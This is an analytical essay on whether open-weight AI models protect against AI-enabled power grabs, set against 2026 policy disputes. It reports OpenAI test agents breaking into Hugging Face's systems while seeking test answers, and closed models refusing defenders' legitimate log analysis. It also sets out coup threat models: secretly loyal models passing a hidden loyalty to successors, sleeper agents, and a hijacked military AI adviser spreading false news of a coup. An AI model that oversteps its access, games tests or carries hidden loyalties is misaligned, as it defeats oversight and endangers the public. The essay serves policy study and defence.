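# Open weights as a safeguard against AI-enabled power grabs

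## Power grabs with AI, and the proposal to prevent them with open weights

In an AI-enabled power grab, a small group illegitimately seizes decisive control of a state or society by using AI to do work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. The group might be the leadership of an AI company, a government, or a faction inside either. One proposed safeguard is to release capable AI models with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Supporters expect that a small group will struggle to use AI against everyone else if everyone has it, and that outsiders who can examine a model can find out whether it secretly serves someone's interests. Critics answer that open models trail the best closed ones, that a model gives people little power without chips, money and institutions, and that nobody can recall or supervise a dangerous model after its release.

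### Open and closed models

A large AI model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The calculation combines the input with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, using huge amounts of text and other data, until the outputs become useful. The trained weights are saved in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can use the model in full.

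A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes this file but usually withholds much else. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review leaves out American open-weight models"), a 2026 article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the common definition, under which the public may download the weights, run them locally and train them further, while the developer need not disclose its training data, complete code or training process. Open weights are therefore only loosely comparable to open-source software. Programmers can read open-source code line by line, but a person who reads the raw numbers in a weights file learns nothing directly about how the model will behave. Published weights can also come with restrictions on their use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models in the American economy together with the House's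 select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, some new Chinese licences oblige large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use it through a chat page or a programming interface. The developer can see the traffic, decide which requests the model will refuse, keep records of who asks for what, change the model at any time and close a customer's account. With an open model, these powers pass to whoever runs the copy. That person can train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning), remove its refusals, and keep using the same version long after the developer has stopped supporting it. The developer cannot take the file back, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, stressed in July 2026. Some users choose an arrangement in between and rent an open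 model from a hosting company. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, in a story that Hindustan Times published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

An incident in July 2026 showed the practical difference. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, but its guardrails blocked the work because they could not identify the staff as the defenders. The staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", as Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC in an interview reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature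 restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face has an interest in open models, and a closed service with better-designed exceptions for defenders might have done as well. Even then, the supplier would have decided what the defenders could do, whereas with GLM 5.2 they decided for themselves.

### Why rulers have needed other people

The fullest account of how AI could help someone take over a country is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an AI-enabled coup as a small group, or even one person, using advanced AI to seize power over a state, and they think it could happen in established democracies. They include cases where an elected leader gradually dismantles the checks on his own office until nothing is left to stop him. "Power grab" is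 slightly wider, since it also covers a company that gains decisive control while the formal government stays in place.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. A ruler needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to produce wealth. Any of these people can refuse, stall, strike or talk to a journalist, and their reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been an important check on power. Coups still succeeded more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions could be enough if other units stayed out of the way. In mature democracies, however, plotters rarely find even a few battalions willing to join, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

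AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people by doing their work. If software can run a ministry and robots can replace infantry, the ruler no longer needs the consent of clerks and soldiers, and a general strike becomes much less effective. After a successful coup, the new ruler could also replace his own supporters with AI, which would make him harder to depose than any earlier autocrat. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, assuming each copy needs about as much computation as a human brain.

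This threat model is a projection. It depends on AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which "AI-Enabled Coups" described in April 2025 as far beyond anything that existed then. Several steps also depend on armed forces giving such systems control of real weapons. The paper predicts that militaries will be cautious, but argues that competition or a crisis could rush them, and that partial automation might be enough because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. That precedent applies only if the remaining human units hesitate to intervene, as units did in those coups. They plausibly would when nobody knows who is winning, but this has never been tested against machines.

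### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make such a seizure much easier.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and institutions. This can happen without a conspiracy. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand that military robots follow his orders. In one scenario, engineers train such robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush of an international crisis nobody decides which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Better rules are hard to write because leaders do have legitimate authority, and because officials may not want a machine to decide which branch of government is legally right in a constitutional crisis.

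An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to advance the interests of one party, the principal, while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. Its main worry is the chief executive of a leading AI company who has already replaced most researchers with obedient AI systems. He tells those systems to build a loyalty to him into the next generation of models, each generation passes it to its successor, and eventually a ministry of defence buys the result. Researchers have already shown that part of this scenario is possible by training "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that the known examples of such deception were basic and easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. It expects automated AI research to remove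 the need for that human work. It thinks the deception could perhaps also become hard to discover, if auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit or cannot see the model's internals and training data.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. It is dangerous even if no army or ministry ever deploys AI, since those few could use it to design weapons, hack other people's systems or plan a political campaign that opponents cannot match. The authors expect access to narrow both across the industry and within each company. Fewer companies may have the most powerful AI because training costs keep rising (one estimate they cite puts the largest training run above a billion dollars by the start of 2027), a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull away from its rivals, and a government may merge competing projects into one. Within a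 company, executives can demand versions without restrictions, and the human researchers who now share access may lose it along with their jobs.

The three reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI for AI research could build secret loyalties into models that others lack the tools to detect. A secretly loyal model could also perform at full capability only for its principal, who would then have exclusive access while the public believed it was using the same product.

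### Who might attempt it

The most likely perpetrators on Forethought's list are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They start with different advantages, which affects what a safeguard has to stop.

The leaders of an AI laboratory have the AI capability but lack an army and legal authority. In the authors' illustration, a company automates its staff's work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses the drones against key officials.

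A government already has soldiers, police and a claim to obedience. It may lack the best models, but it can demand them on grounds of national security or bring all advanced development under one agency. In the corresponding scenario, a president uses exclusive access to the best models to win elections by landslides, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, until he can dissolve the legislature without much resistance and without ever having to defeat the army.

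An insider faction has temporary privileged access, which may be enough to seize power even though the faction controls neither the company nor the state. In one hypothetical scenario, nearly all members of a military consult the same AI adviser, and a handful of officers have clearance for the strongest hacking tools. The officers break into the adviser and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A senior employee who tampers with a model during training would belong in the same category.

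Forethought recommends countering all of them with rules for legitimate use, technical measures that enforce those rules, and spreading information, authority and capability among many actors. The case for open weights falls under the third approach, though Forethought does not go as far as recommending publication of the most dangerous capabilities.

### From OpenAI's founding to the licensing debate

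The idea that wide distribution guards against concentrated power is older than the models it is now applied to. Sam Altman and Elon Musk explained their plan for OpenAI in interviews with the journalist Steven Levy when they launched it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Musk reasoned that if as many people as possible had AI, no individual or small group could use it to hold a decisive advantage. Altman argued that societies already contain malicious people through the combined strength of the well-meaning majority, but that nothing could counter a single AI far stronger than everything else if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. They were talking about AI technology in general, not model weights in particular.

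Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied within days in an essay titled *Should AI Be Open?* He took the danger of a malicious monopolist seriously but objected that the balance Altman described needs time to form. If AI improves gradually through the human range of ability, many parties can hold comparable systems and check one another. If it jumps quickly from well below human ability to far above it, publishing it gives careful and careless people the decisive technology at the same time, and the careless may act first. He also thought that the harder problem was keeping a very capable AI under anyone's control, and that openness would use up the lead time in which a conscientious developer might solve it. In his view, OpenAI was reducing the risk of a malicious monopolist by raising these other risks. The two sides disagreed more about how fast capabilities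 would arrive than about human nature, and that disagreement is still open.

By 2023 several researchers had proposed regulating the most capable models through standards and possibly licences. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), by Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues against the proposal. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because no maker can guarantee harmless use. In his view, a regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service. People inside the companies would keep the full model, which is far more powerful than the service, so the rule would create the imbalance of power that a free society should fear. He argues that it would also fail to contain the technology, because weights are just numbers that a thief can copy,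 and a rich organisation could train its own model for "$100m or so". Only people with neither great resources nor a willingness to steal would be left without access.

Howard's second route past the restrictions assumed that thousands of large firms could afford to train a model, but a price above a billion dollars shuts most of them out. Rising costs strengthen his main point, though, because fewer companies then have a full model of their own and everyone else depends more on what those companies choose to release. Like Altman in 2015, he expects the many well-meaning users to outmatch the few malicious ones, and he supports this mainly by analogy with the Enlightenment and open-source software. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, but to leave model development unrestricted.

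### The dispute of July 2026

The argument reached Washington because of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model on 16 July 2026, and it ranked among the most capable anywhere (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). It came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of copying an American model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of possible sanctions, and American companies began to fear restrictions on open models in general.

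Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face were among the first signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Musk and Altman, who had argued in 2015 for spreading AI, publicly welcomed the letter.

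The signatories argue mainly from economics. They say open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models at an affordable price, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They grant that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They come closest to discussing power grabs when they write that competition keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands" and that reliance on closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", but the first phrase concerns money and the second resilience. They do not mention coups, loyalties or a government that turns AI on its citizens. Many of the signatories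 also sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from cheap models. This interest does not refute their arguments, but the breadth of the coalition is only weak evidence that industry believes open weights protect constitutional government.

Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as a cover for its closed-model business. On 27 July Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He wrote that whether the government's models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this danger, since the worst of them might be trained in secret and given only to the army and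 the security service. His second fear is misuse by criminals and terrorists, together with models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights increase these risks, and he doubts, mainly because of biology, that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

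Amodei's first fear is a form of power concentration. He uses the word "irrelevant" about the authoritarian state's own models, and there he is surely right, since a regime gains no power over its people by publishing its models and can keep them secret without losing any. He does not discuss whether people with other open models could resist such a regime. Neither of his two scenarios involves the people who run a democracy's laboratories or government seizing power within it, which is the case at the centre of Forethought's work.

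### What governments have decided since

The United States has so far restricted little. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government obtain access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed companies the resulting test framework. According to Xinhua's summary of American reports, people familiar with the framework said that it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, that submission is voluntary, and that open-weight models are outside it for now. An open model that makes a leap in capability could still face review later. This arrangement could both reduce and increase the risk of a power grab, because officials learn what a laboratory has built but also get to use it before the public does. Later in August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security,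 which did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Chinese models have drawn more attention. A Department of Homeland Security order already bars the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that on 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration was meanwhile discussing a milder step, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to the Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times, it had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Industry pressure continued, and on 2 December *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve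 access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported an appeal to Congress from the Business Software Alliance.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more relevant to the Forethought scenarios than anything about open weights is. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

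China's leaders present themselves as champions of openness, and the State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The committee's investigators also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. The investigators are hostile to Beijing, but if they are right, the supply of strong open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies and on a government that could order them to stop releasing models. Copies already in circulation would remain available but become outdated.

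In all these decisions, officials and lawmakers have argued about dependence on China, hacking and stolen technology. They have said little about how open weights would stop a seizure of power, so the table below sets out the claims that the proposal needs to make. The proposal addresses exclusive access most directly, because publishing weights changes who has access. It helps least against singular loyalty, since a ruler can command obedient machines whether or not the public has its own models.

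| Risk factor | What it gives the group that wants power | What open weights should do about it | What that effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Soldiers, police and officials that never refuse an order | Give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens AI help that does not answer to the ruler; let public bodies avoid a single supplier | Institutions that can still act on what they learn, and some limit on who commands the machines |
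| Secret loyalty | Hidden control of systems that others trust | Let independent researchers search the weights for a concealed principal; let institutions run a model that outsiders have examined | Methods that can find a well-hidden loyalty, and proof that the published model is the one in use |
| Exclusive access | Weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy that nobody else can match | Put comparable capabilities in many hands, so that others can notice an attempt and resist it | Open models close enough to the frontier, and the chips and money to run them |

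## How widely held models could stop one group from taking control

Supporters of open weights expect publication to keep exclusive access from turning into a power grab. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. A small group can seize control of a country only if it has a large advantage over everyone who would resist.
2. Exclusive access to the most powerful AI can give a group that advantage.
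3. When a developer publishes a model's weights, access to that model stops being exclusive.
4. Other people then use the same capabilities to detect an attempt, resist it, and compete with the group before it becomes dominant.

If all four claims are true, publishing the weights of capable models makes a power grab less likely. The claim about exclusive access comes from Forethought, which also accepts much of the other three. It argues that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check.

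The premise that publication ends exclusivity is true almost by definition for the published model. Whether it holds for the strongest capabilities in existence is an empirical question, because the developer may hold back a better model and most people lack the chips to run a large one. The other premises are also empirical. The history of coups offers some evidence about how large an advantage plotters need. Any estimate of the value of exclusive access is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. The premise that people would use their copies to resist is a prediction about behaviour under pressure, and it has the least evidence. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that publication does not help terrorists and criminals so much that it does more harm than good.

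### How other holders might stop an attempt

Forethought's scenarios illustrate how other model holders could respond. If officers hacked the military's AI adviser, a unit with an independent model could get a second opinion, and defenders with equally good hacking tools might have fixed the vulnerability beforehand. If a president used AI strategists to dismantle the checks on his office through a series of small legal changes, opposition parties and newspapers with equally good AI strategists could work out the combined effect. The company that automates its staff can raise trillions of dollars only because nobody else sells the same labour. Rivals with a comparable model could sell it too, and competition would limit the profits that pay for the company's factories and robots.

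The argument is most convincing for the president, because his takeover is slow. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson described such takeovers as long struggles between two sides manoeuvring against each other. His example was Venezuela, whose leader spent time in jail before he won office and became an autocrat. Davidson thinks a ruler would gain a big strategic advantage if he controlled powerful AI and could deny similar AI to his opponents. Publishing the weights would prevent him from denying it to them. His opponents would then have months or years to use their AI, as long as they could still contest his power through courts and elections.

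The premise that plotters need a large advantage over everyone else is too strong for a sudden military coup. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and declare victory, or gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone in the room supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can succeed in this way even if the rest prefer the old government, because the rest do not know that they agree with each other. Davidson applies the same reasoning to military robots. If a tenth of a country's robots were secretly loyal to the plotters and the others were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth would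 be enough for a coup.

In such a coup, widely held AI would matter less for matching the plotters' weapons than for letting the passive majority of soldiers discover, within hours, that the announcement of victory was false and that other units were also refusing. An independent model might help by exposing a forged broadcast or a compromised adviser. But the soldiers lack confidence in each other, and it is not obvious that a model on their own computers would give them that any better than a telephone would.

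### Coup risk against proliferation risk

Publication would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Forethought therefore compares two risks for each possible set of holders. Coup risk is the danger that a holder uses the capability to seize power, and proliferation risk is the danger that terrorists or hostile states obtain it.

Forethought rates the coup risk as very high when only one actor has a dangerous capability. Sharing it with several trusted parties, such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of both the legislature and the executive, lets them watch and counter one another while keeping it from the public. Giving it to everyone would do the most to end exclusive access, but would also give it to the people the restrictions were meant to stop. Forethought also considers letting nobody use the capability, which is safe only if nobody can get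 around the guardrails, because anyone who did would have sole access to it.

The authors attach no numbers to this comparison, so it cannot say how many trusted parties are enough. It does suggest that the most valuable step is the one from a single holder to a few independent ones. They add that most AI capabilities are harmless enough to make public. For the four that matter most in a coup, their advice differs:

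| Capability | Who should have it, on Forethought's advice | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | No wide sharing; several government bodies, including the legislature, oversee development and use | Private companies should not research weapons that could enable a coup without government supervision |
| Hacking | At first only people who secure critical systems, above all in AI companies and the military; others once those systems are safe | Several parties watch the defenders, in case one of them exploits a weakness instead of repairing it |
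| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and public evaluation bodies | A small group with much better models or more computing power could build loyalties that nobody else can detect |
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public wherever possible; otherwise board members, employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Catastrophic harm from wide sharing seems unlikely, while a sole holder might gain an overwhelming advantage |

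Only the last row supports giving everyone a capability from the start. Access to hacking capabilities might follow after a delay. This is still substantial support for openness, because a president would use strategy and persuasion in a slow takeover, and other people's access should help most against that kind of takeover.

A general-purpose model contains all its capabilities in one file. A company that runs a closed service can answer questions about election law and refuse requests to break into a power station, but once it publishes the weights, users can train the refusals away. Unless developers can leave dangerous skills out of a model altogether, publishing its strategic ability also means publishing its ability to hack. Forethought's advice therefore fits open weights well for models with weak military and hacking skills, and less well as those skills grow.

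Its scheme for the more dangerous capabilities also relies on supervision. It would give trusted parties the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives or, where they cannot have the capability itself, records of how others use it. Publishing the weights would give people the capability but would not let them see how the executives use it.

### What publication adds

Sharing models with trusted parties depends on someone drawing up the list and continuing to honour it, and that person may be the one the list is supposed to restrain. Forethought concedes there is a real risk that a powerful leader would remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that other powerful people would resist some of the removals, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they happened to find no obstacles.

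The strongest reason to prefer publishing weights to a well-run scheme of trusted access is that once thousands of people have copied a file, neither the developer nor the government can take it back from all of them. Under trusted access, a leader who is planning several years ahead can let an auditor's contract lapse or close a journalist's account with few people noticing. To get rid of downloaded models, he would have to search homes, offices and foreign servers, which would alert the people he hoped to surprise. If Forethought is right about opportunists, a safeguard this hard to remove should deter many of them.

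A supplier can also make a model worse without cutting off a customer's access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing AI. Researchers protested and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it. A person running a fixed copy of a model does not face this problem, because the file stays the same. Yet Konwinski does not want "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and advanced models, though he admits it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

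Published weights cannot be recalled, but a developer can keep its next model closed. The Japanese technology site @IT (2026), summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Meta published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, that Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and that OpenAI went from open to closed and back again with gpt-oss. The wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has also grown, to more than 100 days for many American models, compared with 10 to 14 for Chinese ones. A government or company that wants to end public access can therefore stop new releases and wait for the existing copies to become outdated. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for people to run on their own machines, so most of its users depend on a data centre that the authorities can find. A government could also ban the use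 of open models, and although the files would survive, courts, banks and newspapers would probably obey the ban.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An American order in June 2026 showed how quickly people can lose access to a closed model. Claude Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model. It was Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 itself only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 12 June, days after Fable's release, the company received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an export licence for any foreign person to use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *The US Just Switched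 Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* (2026), by the consultancy Futurum Group, explains that Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everybody, though its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government's information came from a trusted partner that CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).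 Anthropic has an interest in calling the problem small, and neither side has described the technical changes that settled the matter, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was proportionate.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after an interruption of almost three weeks. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) reported on an open letter in which researchers and industry figures, including some from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, said the ban was harming efforts to protect the internet.

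Nobody has shown that the officials behind the order wanted power for themselves, but the episode matters here because one letter from a cabinet member was enough to cut off hundreds of millions of people from a model. They lost access on the day the letter arrived, without a new law or a prior court ruling. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and it said this order did not follow one. The administration was already in conflict with the company. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge had put the label on hold, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

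The way access returned also matters for the idea of trusted parties. About a week before the controls ended, the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and government agencies. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came back for the public, Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations that the federal government had approved. Sharing the model with several parties may have been sensible security policy. But the executive approved the recipients, while Forethought wants holders who can check the executive as well as the company.

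If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, anyone with a copy could have kept the model despite the letter. The Commerce Department would have seen this as the danger, because foreign hackers would have kept their copies too, and could have removed the safeguards themselves without needing a jailbreak.

### The defence of Hugging Face

A month later, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's test agents after closed models refused to help. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its existing monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had already spotted the intrusion when staff brought in GLM 5.2 to find out what the attackers had done. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Fortune (2026) both reported instead that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack.

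To do this they had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions, reconstruct the order of events, and work out which passwords and keys the attackers had touched. The closed models' filters had blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. GLM 5.2 did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It ran on Hugging Face's own servers, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

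This is evidence that people can use an open model to defend themselves when closed ones refuse. The open model was good enough even though OpenAI says the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a still more capable unreleased model. However, reading an attacker's log is probably easier than stopping the attacker. The agents were also looking for the answers to a test, not trying to seize anything politically important. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their actions failed and that they only simulated their destructive commands. A group trying to take over a country would try harder to hide and would be more willing to cause damage.

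Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It also said it did not yet know whether the attackers were using a closed model or an unrestricted open one, and they could have used an open model just as easily.

OpenAI already ran a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its closed models, but Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in the industry, was not in it when it needed help. OpenAI (2026) added it after the attack. Supporters of trusted sharing can reply that this fixed the omission, but a provincial newspaper or a small trade union would be much easier to overlook. In a power grab, the organisations that matter may be ones that no official thought to approve in advance, and they could still use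 a model whose weights had been published.

### Whether competing closed laboratories would be enough

Some of this protection could come from competition alone. If several companies have models of similar strength, a customer refused by one can go to another, and no chief executive has capabilities that the rest of the world lacks. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell their best models, and selling them avoids the risks of publishing them. Much of the evidence from the summer is compatible with this view. Anthropic said during the suspension that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable. Hugging Face at first described refusals by several providers, but Forlini names only Anthropic's Opus and Fable as refusing, so other closed models might have helped.

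Competition is a weaker check on a government that has authority over all the competitors. NDTV Profit reported that in the same month as the Fable order, OpenAI agreed to a similar official request and at first limited GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners", while warning that such oversight should not become the long-term default. A customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have been subject to the same government. Published weights, particularly from another country, do not have this weakness once people have downloaded them. Competing laboratories are a better check on a company's leaders than on a head of state, so open weights would add most against a head of state.

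Competition also may not last, since Forethought expects fewer companies to remain at the frontier. A leader could extend its advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on rivals, or sabotaging them. A congressional commission has already endorsed the idea of a single national project.

Forethought opposes merging AI projects into one unless other risks make it necessary. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties. The project could not credibly check them either, because the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty. When several projects have similar ability, their systems can monitor each other in sensitive positions, and an army that buys from all of them does not depend entirely on one supplier's honesty or security. A single project would also have less reason to let others use its best models, because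 it would have no competitors to lose customers to.

The paper also acknowledges benefits of a single project. It would not have to race against domestic rivals, could spend more on safety, and might protect its weights better from foreign spies. If a government does centralise, the paper recommends that it let several organisations sell access to the resulting models and have legislators, courts and preferably allied countries supervise the project.

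Open weights would be a poor substitute for these protections after a merger, because the merged project would decide whether to publish new models and would have security reasons to refuse. Someone outside the project would have to train the next open model, so the safeguard depends on there still being several independent developers.

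## Whether a model months behind the leader is enough

Even when several independent developers publish their models, the best open model is usually weaker than the best closed one. If the head of a leading laboratory, or a government using its work, tried to seize power, people relying on open models would face a better-equipped opponent. Their chances of stopping the attempt would depend on how far behind their models were and on what the opponent could do before they caught up.

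### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the first five months of 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

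This average depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly". Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled results. It used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The size of the gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models were 8 points behind on the index, and Epoch found separately that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models gain 8 points in about seven months.

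Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), has the newest figures, from 3 December, and uses a different index. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so the release-day figure is always lower than the average. The best American open model, Amazon's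 Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Raschka's figures for earlier models follow no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The size of the lead also depends on the index. On the one Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337. On another index by the same company, it led by 65 to 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also estimated that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, but gave no method for that estimate.

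Hacking is one of the capabilities that matter most in a coup, and open models seem to be further behind in it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats this second result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had gained ground.

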